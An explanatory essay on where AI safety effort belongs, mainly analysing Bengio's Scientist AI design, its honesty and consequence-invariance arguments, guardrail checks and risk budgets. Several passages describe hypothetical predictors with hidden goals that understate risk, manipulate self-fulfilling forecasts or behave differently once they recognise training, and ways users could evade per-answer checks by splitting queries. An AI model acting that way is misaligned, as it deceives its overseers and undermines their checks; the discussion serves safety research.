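# Where AI safety effort should go: the world model, the planner or control of access

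## The parts of the system and where a safety measure can sit

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a given action. A planner searches over possible actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome scores best. A weather model forecasts storms but has no planner, so people decide how to respond. A robot that simulates several ways of stacking crates before it moves its arm uses both a world model and a planner.

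The distinction between the world model and the planner matters for safety because a prediction does little until someone or something acts on it. Researchers disagree about where the precautions should go. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and founder of the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a highly capable predictor with no goals of its own, which he calls Scientist AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines that plan and act. In his slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) wrote that they should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). There is also a case for leaving both parts alone and controlling who may connect a planner to a powerful model.

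### Prediction and choice

In Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, LeCun says the world model's job is to "predict what the outcome of a series of actions is going to be", which doesn't include judging whether that outcome is good. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and gives practical reasons for keeping them separate. An engineer who combines them cannot tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions or a wrong objective, and cannot reuse one model with many planners. That reuse is convenient for engineers, but it is also most of the safety problem, because a planner with a harmful objective can use the same model.

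The planner needs a rule for scoring what the model predicts. This rule is the cost function, and lower cost is better. Write *s* for the present situation, *a* for a candidate action or sequence of actions, and *o* for an outcome. The world model supplies P(o | s, a), the probability of each outcome if the system takes that action. The cost function supplies C(o), a number for how bad the outcome is. The expected cost of an action is then

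expected cost of a = Σ P(o | s, a) × C(o), summed over all outcomes o

and the planner picks the action for which this sum is lowest. Everything the system knows about the world sits in P, and everything its designers want sits in C. Swap C and keep P, and the same model of city traffic that routed ambulances will route a getaway car.

Some systems don't divide this neatly into parts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that searches a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, because training has built the planning into its learned behaviour. The network has no separate planner that could be removed. The question of where to put safety effort is clearest for systems with separable parts, which both Bengio and LeCun propose to build.

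A scaffold is code that calls a model, and possibly other tools, to produce answers or actions. It may contain a planner. The deployment layer is everything around a trained model in use, including the scaffold, checks on outputs, permissions to use tools and rules of access. In the design described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the deployment layer can release an answer, withhold it, or test it for danger before releasing it.

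### How a predictor ends up pursuing goals

The central component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It keeps no memory between queries, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer. Suppose someone writes a loop around it that lists possible actions and queries the Predictor for the likely results of each. The loop scores those results with a cost function, carries out the action with the lowest expected cost, and adds what happened to the next round of queries. The combined system pursues a goal, even though the Predictor's parameters have not changed.

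In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or inadvertently, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. This is simpler than the loop above because the plan comes from the model's knowledge of how agents behave, so it needs no separate search. Feeding each new observation back in also gives the system a continually updated picture of its own circumstances, which the stateless model lacks. Similarly, the guarantees in their 2026 paper concern goals arising inside the Predictor and do not rule out its use as a component of an agentic system.

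A system is non-agentic if it does not choose its outputs in order to bring about preferred outcomes. A model may be non-agentic when it leaves training but be part of an agentic product a month later. If the model lacks only a planner, whoever deploys it chooses whether to keep it non-agentic, and someone else can add a planner later.

Training can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified, which Bengio's group calls implicit agency. A model with this problem could be dangerous even without an outside planner, so leaving out the planner would not solve it.

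At LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, break agency into three pillars, which helps in seeing what a planner adds:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads there. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing.
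- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, including by reasoning.

Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness are each a matter of degree, and an entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. A highly intelligent system with a strong goal but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goal has no reason to use them in any particular direction. According to the same paper, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but it "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding".

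Attaching a planner to a predictor does not change the knowledge in the model. Goal-directedness comes from the cost function, which is a rule for preferring some outcomes to others. The system's affordances come from the permissions that let the scaffold open a valve or place an order.

Scientist AI sets out to limit those two pillars. Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk, but they restrict two for redundancy. That redundancy seems well worth having against goals that emerge by accident in training. It helps much less against a scaffold, because one piece of outside code can supply both the cost function and the tools. The model still has intelligence, the pillar an outsider would have found hard to supply.

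### A water-treatment plant with two guardrails

An invented example shows how the parts can fail separately. A software controller runs a town's water-treatment plant and has to choose between two plans for the night. Plan A keeps the full disinfection cycle and costs 100, while plan B shortens the cycle and costs 80. The true probability that unsafe water reaches households is 0.1% under plan A and 5% under plan B.

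The plant has two safeguards, and the literature calls both of them guardrails, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

LeCun's kind of safety measure, the guardrail objective, sits inside the planner. It is a cost term or constraint that penalises harmful plans or rules them out. In LeCun's (2023) slides for a talk at MIT, guardrail costs apply to every step of the predicted future, alongside the cost that measures progress on the task. He identifies this arrangement with model predictive control, an established engineering method in which a controller simulates some way ahead and optimises its actions against the simulation. At the plant, the guardrail objective adds a penalty of 1,000 times the probability of harm to the running cost, which means the designers have set the cost of one incident of unsafe water at 1,000 in the formula above.

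Bengio's kind of guardrail, a guardrail check, sits outside the planner and blocks any answer or action whose estimated risk of harm is too high. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the check compares the predicted risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If the result passes a set threshold, the system returns no prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback. The plant's check is cruder and blocks any plan with more than a 1% estimated chance of harm. Unlike a guardrail objective, which influences which plan the search finds, a guardrail check only accepts or rejects the finished plan.

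Both safeguards take their estimate of harm from the same world model. The table gives the scores in four situations.

| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Planner picks | Would the 1% check stop B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, harm penalty 1,000 | 101 | 130 | A | Yes |
| Model wrongly gives B a 0.5% risk, penalty 1,000 | 101 | 85 | B | No |
| Accurate model, penalty only 100 | 100.1 | 85 | B | Yes |
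| Accurate model in a stranger's hands, harm *rewarded* at 1,000 | 99 | 30 | B | The stranger leaves the check out |

With an accurate model and a sensible penalty, the dearer and safer plan wins. Plan B would have failed the check in any case.

In the second situation, both safeguards fail because they rely on the same estimate, which understates the risk of plan B by a factor of ten. The penalty and the threshold themselves are sound. The planner starts to prefer B once the estimate drops below 2.1%, and the check stops blocking B at 1%. Between those figures, only the check prevents B, and below 1% neither safeguard does. An error of this size is also hard to detect from experience. Harm would occur about once in 20 nights of plan B at a 5% risk and about once in 200 at 0.5%, and no operator would repeatedly risk poisoning the town to find out which rate is right.

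In the third situation, the fault is in the penalty. The model correctly estimates a 5% chance of harm, but the designers have set the penalty for harm below about 408, so saving 20 on the running cost outweighs the risk. The outside check does help here because it does not depend on the penalty, but it would not have helped if the same designers had set its threshold at 10%.

A more cautious scoring rule does not settle the matter either. LeCun notes that a planner can optimise for the worst case instead of the average. Taken literally, that rule picks plan B even with the accurate model and the full penalty, because unsafe water is possible under both plans and the worst cases come to 1,100 and 1,080. The rule only works if someone first decides which outcomes are too improbable to count, and that decision again relies on the model's probabilities.

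The stranger in the last row has a copy of the accurate model and wants to hurt the town. He subtracts 1,000 times the probability of harm, where the operator added it, so plan B now beats plan A by a wide margin. He hardly needs the model to choose between two plans. But to search ten thousand ways of running the plant, he needs a model that ranks their dangers correctly, and each improvement in its accuracy makes his search more reliable.

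### Three places to put the effort

Work on the world model addresses the second situation, in which the estimate of harm was wrong. One aim is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. Bengio's group also wants the predictor to be honest, meaning that the probabilities it reports depend only on evidence and prior assumptions, not on the effects the report will have in the world. An honest model can still be mistaken, but honesty rules out the possibility that the 0.5% was low *because* a low figure would get plan B approved. This is why LawZero puts its effort into how the Predictor is trained.

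Work on the planner addresses the third situation, in which the estimate was right but the system gave it too little weight. This work involves setting the cost function and its constraints. Even with accurate predictions, someone has to decide what counts as harm and how much of the task to give up to avoid it. A guardrail check doesn't fit neatly into this division because it sits outside the planner and compensates for some of the planner's faults, but is only as reliable as the model it uses.

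Control of access can stop the stranger, either by keeping the model from him or by letting him use it only through a service that refuses some queries and monitors for loops like the one described above. Better calibration would only help him, and he will use his own cost function. If the developer has released open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download, run and modify, it has lost most of its control over access. Fornasiere and colleagues write that their own system could still be misused and that access to it will have to be restricted and regulated.

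Restricting access would not have protected the town in the two cases before the stranger appeared, because the operator who ran plan B was authorized to use the model.

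## The case for the world model: training a predictor to be honest

The case for working on the world model starts from failures like the water plant's, where the penalty and the threshold were sound but the town was still in danger because the model put the risk of plan B at 0.5% instead of 5%. Such an error is less serious when it comes from ignorance, which does not systematically favour one plan over another. A model with a hidden goal could understate the risk of only the plans that serve that goal and be accurate about everything else.

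Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 as a safer path than the generalist agents that the leading AI companies are building. They make the fullest argument for it in their 2026 paper on honesty, revised in July. They claim that one training process can make the Predictor accurate and a hidden goal unlikely, so a developer would not have to give up accuracy to get safety. They have not yet presented a trained Predictor, and they give requirements but no finished algorithm for the first stage, which converts the training data.

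### Separating what is true from what someone said

Ordinary language models learn to continue text. People write text to persuade, sell or reassure, so a model that imitates it picks up their goal-seeking habits and their false statements. Bengio and colleagues want to change the training data. An automated process called contextualization would turn every source into two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

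Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. Training on each page makes an ordinary model slightly more likely to repeat the claim. After contextualization, the same pages are evidence about the people who wrote them, and it is true that those people made the claim, whatever the shape of the Earth.

The method also handles text that makes no factual claim. "Red is the best color" has no obvious truth value, but "Yoshua Bengio said that red is the best color" does. The method treats moral claims the same way, so the designers don't have to decide whether moral claims can be true. But they also don't guarantee that the Predictor will get moral questions right.

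A user can then ask the Predictor about the same claim in two ways. Bengio (2025) told a workshop audience in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that asking whether someone would say X returns a prediction of what a person would write, much like a language model's output. A guardrail check needs the Predictor's own estimate, which the user gets by asking whether X is true.

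Nearly all the data outside mathematics, code and measurement consists of communication acts, including most of what scientists write, so the Predictor would get little direct practice in the form of question that matters most for safety. A second, practical drawback is that the Predictor has to be trained from scratch, because existing language models have already learned from raw text. Bengio and colleagues would accept a fine-tuned language model only as an experiment to compare the two approaches.

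An audience member asked Bengio what would stop an attacker who knew about the method from planting false data. He answered that developers should give the factual form only to data they are sure of and should secure the pipeline that collects it. A planted web page would then count only as evidence that somebody published it. The 2026 paper concedes that this does not rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself. The contextualizer seems the weaker spot, because a falsehood it marked as factual would be treated in training like a measurement.

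### The Bayesian posterior as the target

Training needs something to aim at. Bengio and colleagues chose the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after starting from prior assumptions and updating them on the data. If H is a possible explanation of the data D, then

P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H)

The prior, P(H), gives more weight to explanations with short descriptions. The likelihood, P(D | H), measures how well an explanation accounts for the data. To predict an event, one averages the predictions of all the explanations, weighting each by its explanation's posterior probability.

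In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio explains why the averaging matters. Standard training methods tend to settle on one explanation that fits the data and ignore others that fit about as well. If an ignored explanation predicts a disaster, the model can be confidently wrong about the disaster.

Here is how that could happen at the water plant, with invented numbers. A neighbouring town with the same source water has run the shortened cycle for 20 nights without an incident. One explanation is that nothing in the water survives the shortened cycle, and the risk of an incident is 0.1% a night. The other is that the water contains a resistant organism, the risk is 10% a night, and the town has been lucky. If both are equally likely at the start, the posterior probability of the organism is still about 11%, because 20 safe nights have a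 probability of 98% under the first explanation and 12% under the second.

A model that keeps only the more probable explanation estimates the risk at 0.1%, so plan B passes the plant's 1% check. Weighting both explanations by their posterior probabilities gives 0.11 × 10% + 0.89 × 0.1%, or about 1.2%, and the check stops the plan.

Bengio worries much more about a model leaving out a plausible explanation than about it taking a wrong one seriously, which mostly makes it too cautious. The dangerous omission is also hard to find, because sampling explanations from the model won't reveal one to which it gives almost no probability. He suggests searching more widely and making sure that the model considers every theory in the human literature, but that still leaves the theories that people have missed too.

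The 2026 paper turns this into a requirement that the training loss be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and above zero otherwise. The posterior is honest by the paper's definition, but it can be badly wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor. Nobody can compute it exactly at this scale, so the accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow. They hold only if at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct and the data keep adding information about it.

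### The Explainer

A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for whatever the Predictor is evaluating. For unsafe water, it might propose "the source water contains a resistant organism". Such statements are called latent because no record states them as observed facts. The Predictor then supplies the probabilities. In the example, the organism has an 11% chance of being present, and the probability of unsafe water is 10% if it is present and 0.1% if it is not. Averaging over the proposed statements gives the 1.2% and leaves a trace that a person can read.

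In training, the Explainer helps with the shortage of factual data. Whenever a record shows that a source asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the assertion. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to X each time it explains why a source said X. If a hundred laboratories report that a compound has some property, the property explains all the reports more compactly than a hundred separate motives would.

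This works well for the compound but is less reassuring where a whole profession repeats the same mistake, since "X is true" may then be the most compact explanation of what everyone says. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will usually dominate and that the Predictor will read statements as people mean them. They argue for both assumptions informally and want them tested, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio picked the meaning of these latent statements, which could drift away from their wording. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but cannot completely rule it out.

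In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues set a lower safety standard for the generator, which proposes explanations, than for the estimator, which evaluates them. The generator may even produce self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates them. The idea comes from the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but trusted verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. But the estimator can only evaluate the arguments it receives. If none of them mentions the resistant organism, the organism is left out of the average, and the estimate falls back towards 0.1%.

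### Epistemic caution

Even a well-trained Predictor will differ from the posterior somewhere. The errors that Bengio and colleagues most want to avoid are confident answers that the posterior does not support. They call the absence of such errors epistemic caution and define it with a tolerance, ρ. The Predictor fails on a query if

- it reports a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or
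- it reports a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 2% and the evidence supports 5% for plan B, a report of 0.5% is a failure. A report of 3% is inaccurate but passes. A training process is cautious if the share of failures among the queries that come up in use shrinks towards zero as training continues.

The proof that Scientist AI has this property is only a few lines long. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor and the posterior. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, which means that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare, so failures must become rare as well. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. At any finite stage of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries, and some of the queries that matter most for safety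 are unusual.

Bengio told his audience that such a system might withhold what it could have told, but that its confident answers would be trustworthy. This applies most directly to statements that are already true or false, and statements about future harm are not yet either, so his solution is to ask about the posterior. "The posterior probability of unsafe water tonight is below 1%" is a mathematical claim, which the prior and the data make either true or false. The operator can then use the Predictor's estimate in place of the exact value by leaving a margin for error. If estimates come within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior (an invented figure), an operator with a 1% limit should act only on estimates below 0.7%. Measuring the actual error is future work.

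### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result. He can be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A predictor could learn to do something similar if its answers affect events and training rewards it when the answers match those events.

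Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. It requires that training never favours a model because of what its answers would cause in the world, which rules out several common practices. Developers may not use reinforcement learning that rewards the effects of the Predictor's answers, or update it on the forecasting errors it makes after release. They may not choose between saved versions of the model by how well each did in the field, for example by keeping the one customers liked best. They also may not reward a version for the simulated or expected effects of its answers, even when those effects are good, such as preventing harm.

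The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for giving a probability that differs from the posterior, but not for the event itself. Developers may also record what happened after release and add it to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The guardrail check belongs to the deployment layer, so it can still reject an answer because of its likely effects.

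The design needs an extra step when a prediction changes what it predicts. Suppose a bank is in trouble (the numbers are again invented). If the published probability of a run is under 50%, most depositors stay calm and the true probability is 20%. Otherwise, they panic and the true probability is 99%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% are both accurate, but a forecaster rewarded for its score after the event does better by publishing 99% and causing the run, because near-certain events are easier to forecast.

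Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the Predictor a series of hypothetical questions of the form "if the system published this number, how likely would a run be?" The training signal does not flow back through the published number. The scaffold then chooses between 20% and 99% by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This method depends on the Predictor answering the hypothetical questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

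The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. If the possible futures are relabelled so that the past is unchanged and every set of futures keeps its prior probability, an invariant Predictor gives corresponding answers before and after. In the paper's example, a value moves up or down a number line at random, and the published forecasts can bias its steps. A Predictor that steered the value towards +5 would have to push it up from below and down from above. If the number line is reflected, the same behaviour steers the value towards −5, so an invariant Predictor, which has to behave identically in both cases, cannot single out +5.

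It can steer towards zero, though, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this and adds that the protection depends on how many equally likely counterparts a harmful event has and whether the query language can express them, a caveat it calls critical but does not analyse. Counterparts are easy to find on a number line, but it is much harder to say what the equally likely counterpart of "the operators switch off the monitoring" would be.

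An outsider also can't easily test for the property by questioning a finished Predictor. To show a violation, they would have to find a suitable symmetry of the whole world model and a pair of queries on which the answers differ. Bengio and colleagues agree that this is difficult and reply that developers should build the property into the training objective. One way is to separate the loss for explaining past data from the loss for predicting the future, and to stop the second from altering the explanations. They have not yet shown that this method satisfies the formal definition.

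So the evidence for consequence invariance would have to come from the training code, the data and the record of how the developers selected versions. A customer who received only the finished model would have to trust the developer's claim. The September paper *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (*AI Safety* (2026) for short) supports the Scientist AI design and pairs it with independent verification and operational controls. To verify consequence invariance, the verifier would need access to the developer's training process.

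### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training has random elements, so even without a reward for consequences, it might by chance produce a Predictor that behaves as if it had a harmful goal. The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this.

The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail check in place, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers at all. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in the same band match the posterior about equally well overall. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

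probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands.

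Training is supposed to favour accurate Predictors, so the bands keep a move from high loss to low loss from counting against it. C_bad only measures whether training favours the dangerous Predictors within a band, where all fit equally well.

The following numbers are invented. They keep R_shell fixed at one in a billion and vary C_bad.

| C_bad | Upper bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor |
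|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1, which tells us nothing |
| 1 trillion | 1,000, which tells us nothing either |

Once C_bad reaches 1/R_shell, the theorem is compatible with every trained Predictor being dangerous, however rare such Predictors were at the start.

Bengio argues for a small R_shell by comparing a harmful plan to a game of Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. A Predictor would similarly need to make many well-placed errors to get past its guardrail over a long period. But computers win at Go because training on wins and losses finds these rare strategies quite reliably, which is an example of an enormous C_bad. The rarity of dangerous Predictors therefore helps only if training provides no information about where they are, so the argument depends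 heavily on consequence invariance.

Even then, C_bad could be large by accident. Training responds to features such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, and these might be correlated with danger. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect. Bengio and colleagues argue that the limit should be modest, and suggest checking whether such features can distinguish dangerous Predictors from others with similar loss.

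The argument for a small R_shell is weaker if the Predictor's errors are correlated. The paper's example is a chatbot that could cause severe mental-health harm to 100 users. The harm requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 messages in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is explicitly an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the fraction is this small only because the example does. Suppose instead that one misconception, such as treating growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of recovery, is enough to produce all 10,000 errors, and that 1% of Predictors have it. The fraction is then one in 100. Neural networks generalise by learning shared patterns, so we should expect their errors to be correlated.

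Bengio and colleagues respond that a misconception this broad would clash with other evidence and raise the training loss. An appendix gives a more careful calculation. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with *d* dimensions, roughly one for each possible query, of which *m* matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the harm-relevant part makes up m/d of the total squared error on average. The chance that it makes up a share *v* or more, for v above that average, is at most

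exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d

If d = 10,000 and m = 100, the average share is 1%. These values are invented and far smaller than a real system would have. If a Predictor becomes dangerous when the share reaches 10%, the bound is about 10⁻³¹⁴. If 2% is enough, the bound is about three in a billion, which is still small but some 300 orders of magnitude larger. Nobody can currently check which threshold is right. According to the paper, the protection can also collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

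They acknowledge that no one can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem follows from the limit on C_bad by simple algebra, and the result is reassuring only if R_shell is also small. The safety case needs two further premises. The prior and the dataset must not have been engineered to steer the Predictor, and the posterior itself must be safe behind the guardrail check over the whole period of use, since many small acceptable risks can add up. Readers who reject the limit on C_bad can still argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. But this argument doesn't establish that any particular Predictor is safe, because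 training always stops before full convergence. The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

### Inner optimisers and knowledge that stays hidden

An inner optimiser is a search process that forms inside a network during training and pursues an aim of its own, which need not be specified in the training objective. Bengio and colleagues argue that it does not matter how harmful errors arise, because an inner optimiser would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of them. Such patterns are rare within each loss band, and training does not reward them. At zero loss, the Predictor would match the posterior everywhere, so an inner optimiser could not produce any errors.

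This reply counts patterns of *outputs*, so it is open to the same objection as the chatbot calculation. An inner optimiser is a single mechanism that could generate the whole pattern, so the 10,000 errors need not be independent. The risk therefore depends on how often networks with low loss contain such a mechanism. The appendix has a term for how far random initialisation favours dangerous patterns, and suggests that it could be kept low by starting the network with estimates near 50%, well away from the falsely low estimates of harm that a dangerous Predictor has to give. This is sensible, but it only describes the network before training. Whether training then builds an optimiser is a question about C_bad, on which the paper offers an argument but no measurement.

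A network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer partly addresses this problem, because it has to express its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor has to assign them consistent probabilities. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal representations might never be expressed in words, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

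They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution. If hidden information leads to an answer of "unknown", a cautious operator refuses to act and loses only some usefulness. If it leads to a falsely low estimate of harm, the Predictor has departed from the posterior, and the arguments about caution and rarity apply. The reply to this second case is only as strong as those arguments. The reply to the first also has a weakness, because operators will be tempted to switch off a guardrail that returns "unknown" too often.

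### An experiment on existing models, and an outside critic

One experiment that LawZero lists among its research bears on whether training can shape hidden behaviour, although it used existing language models rather than a Predictor. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a chosen sentence. In some trials they masked part of the activity, as the training technique dropout does, and in others they added random noise. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about which sentence had been disturbed, or how.

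All the models, which had between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, could find the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger. Its accuracy fell when the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests that it already associated each disturbance with the correct name.

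Developers use dropout during training, and the paper discusses whether a model could use signals like this to recognise that it is being trained. If it could, a model with a hidden goal could behave well in training and differently afterwards. This is a reason to want a training process that does not produce hidden goals, but it is not evidence that consequence invariance would achieve that.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the 2026 paper, makes the most direct outside criticism. It argues that training on human text brings back the malicious characters that people write about. Contextualization directly addresses this, if it works. The post also argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. That is a problem with how people use the answers, and it is for the deployment layer to handle.

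The author also objects that observing two things together does not show which causes the other, and that the surest way to find out is to intervene. A system that never acts would therefore learn less about the world and fall behind systems that run their own experiments. A commenter replied that a model could learn a lot about causes by assuming that they come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about them. The response in another comment was that this would make the model an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

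Bengio concedes in his earlier essay that even unlimited observational data can be consistent with several causal models. But the Predictor's data would also include the results of medical studies and other experiments that people have already run. Where nobody has run the relevant experiment, the posterior stays divided between explanations and the honest answer is uncertain. That answer is safe, but it doesn't much help someone who needs a cure. The 2026 paper's answer is that people or the scaffold can gather new evidence and pass it to the Predictor, whose training never rewards it for what it causes. The people and code around the Predictor then decide which experiments to run and which risks to take in running them.

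## What the Scientist AI design leaves to the deployment layer

Most of the theory behind Scientist AI concerns the Predictor, but the design also leaves a lot of safety work to the scaffold, the code around it. Users would never get the Predictor's raw output. The scaffold decides whether to release an answer, chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts like those in the bank example, and can search databases or run simulations when a query needs more information. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, auditable rules for every choice between possible outputs. They also allow tool results to inform the answer to the current query, but not to be used to train the Predictor to steer the world through its tool calls, and every new document must go through contextualization first.

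In an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the guardrail check "a kind of agentic thing". It decides whether to release an answer, and its single goal is to avoid danger. The Predictor can answer without regard to consequences only because the deployment layer takes them into account.

### How the guardrail check works

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor about a harmful event, H, that the designers have named in advance. It asks how likely H would be if the system released the answer, and how likely H would be if the system withheld it. The check compares the two probabilities as log-odds:

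added risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]

If the added risk reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

Both questions describe interventions, such as "what would happen if the system released this answer?" Otherwise, the Predictor could treat a release as ordinary evidence and infer that the answer must be harmless because the check only lets harmless answers through.

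LawZero illustrates the check with a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe works, and a 30% chance of the designated harm if the user learns that figure. LawZero doesn't give the probability of harm if the scaffold withholds the answer, so this example assumes 0.1%. The log-odds of harm are then about −0.85 with the answer and −6.91 without it. The difference of about 6.1 means that answering would multiply the odds of harm by more than 400. Any sensible threshold is far below that, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

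Using log-odds makes the check strict about harms that are otherwise rare. A threshold of 0.05 stops any answer that would raise a risk from 0.1% to 0.105%, but if the risk is already 50%, it stops an answer only if that answer would raise the risk to about 51.2%. This seems right for catastrophes that ought to stay very unlikely, but it is more worrying in a crisis, when each answer can add a full percentage point to the risk and still pass.

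A refusal can also reveal information. If the scaffold answers questions about recipes that fail and withholds answers about recipes that work, a patient user can take "no prediction" as a sign that a recipe may work. The formula handles this badly, because a refusal that helps the user raises the baseline and makes the added risk of answering look smaller. Refusing every question on a dangerous topic would stop refusals from revealing which recipes work, but it would also block some harmless questions.

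### One limit per answer and another for the total

The threshold α applies to one answer at a time. If α is 0.1 and each answer adds 0.05 to the risk, every answer passes. The table starts from a risk of 0.1% and assumes that the increases are additive.

| Answers released | Total added log-odds | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.165% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
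| 100 | 5 | 13% |
| 200 | 10 | 96% |

Whether the increases add up depends on the answers. Repeating a dangerous fact adds little, but a user who splits a recipe into a hundred questions may learn much more from the whole set of answers than you would expect from any one of them. The Predictor keeps no memory, so it can take earlier answers into account only if the scaffold supplies the history. The formal definition allows this but does not require it.

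Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on how much all the released answers together may raise the log-odds of a harmful event, compared with a system that never answers. Their safety bound uses this limit to separate dangerous Predictors from the rest. Keeping every answer below α does not guarantee that the total stays below A_safe, even if the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. Developers have to check or assume that the total stays below A_safe for each harmful event and each way of using the system.

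One way to connect the two limits is to treat A_safe as a budget. If it is 0.5 and the system will release 100 answers, each answer may use 0.005. A public service that gives a million answers would have to keep each one below 0.0000005, and errors in the Predictor's estimates would surely be much larger than that. A running budget looks more practical, because most answers use almost none of it. But the designers would then have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If it resets with every conversation, a user can restore it by starting a new one. Bengio and colleagues leave running totals, resets and changing thresholds to future work.

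Lowering A_safe may also weaken the bound. Under a stricter limit, more Predictors count as dangerous, which may raise R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band.

### Naming the harm

Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of H, the harm to be avoided, as a value judgement for people to make, and the design lets them express it in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a formula for harm in matters that involve people and society, and that it would be foolish to require one. If a description of the harm has several reasonable readings, the Predictor should spread its probability across them. Its estimate of the probability of harm then moves away from zero, and the scaffold will probably withhold the answer. The threshold for withholding answers is also a value judgement, and he thinks society should decide how much risk to accept for each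 kind of harm.

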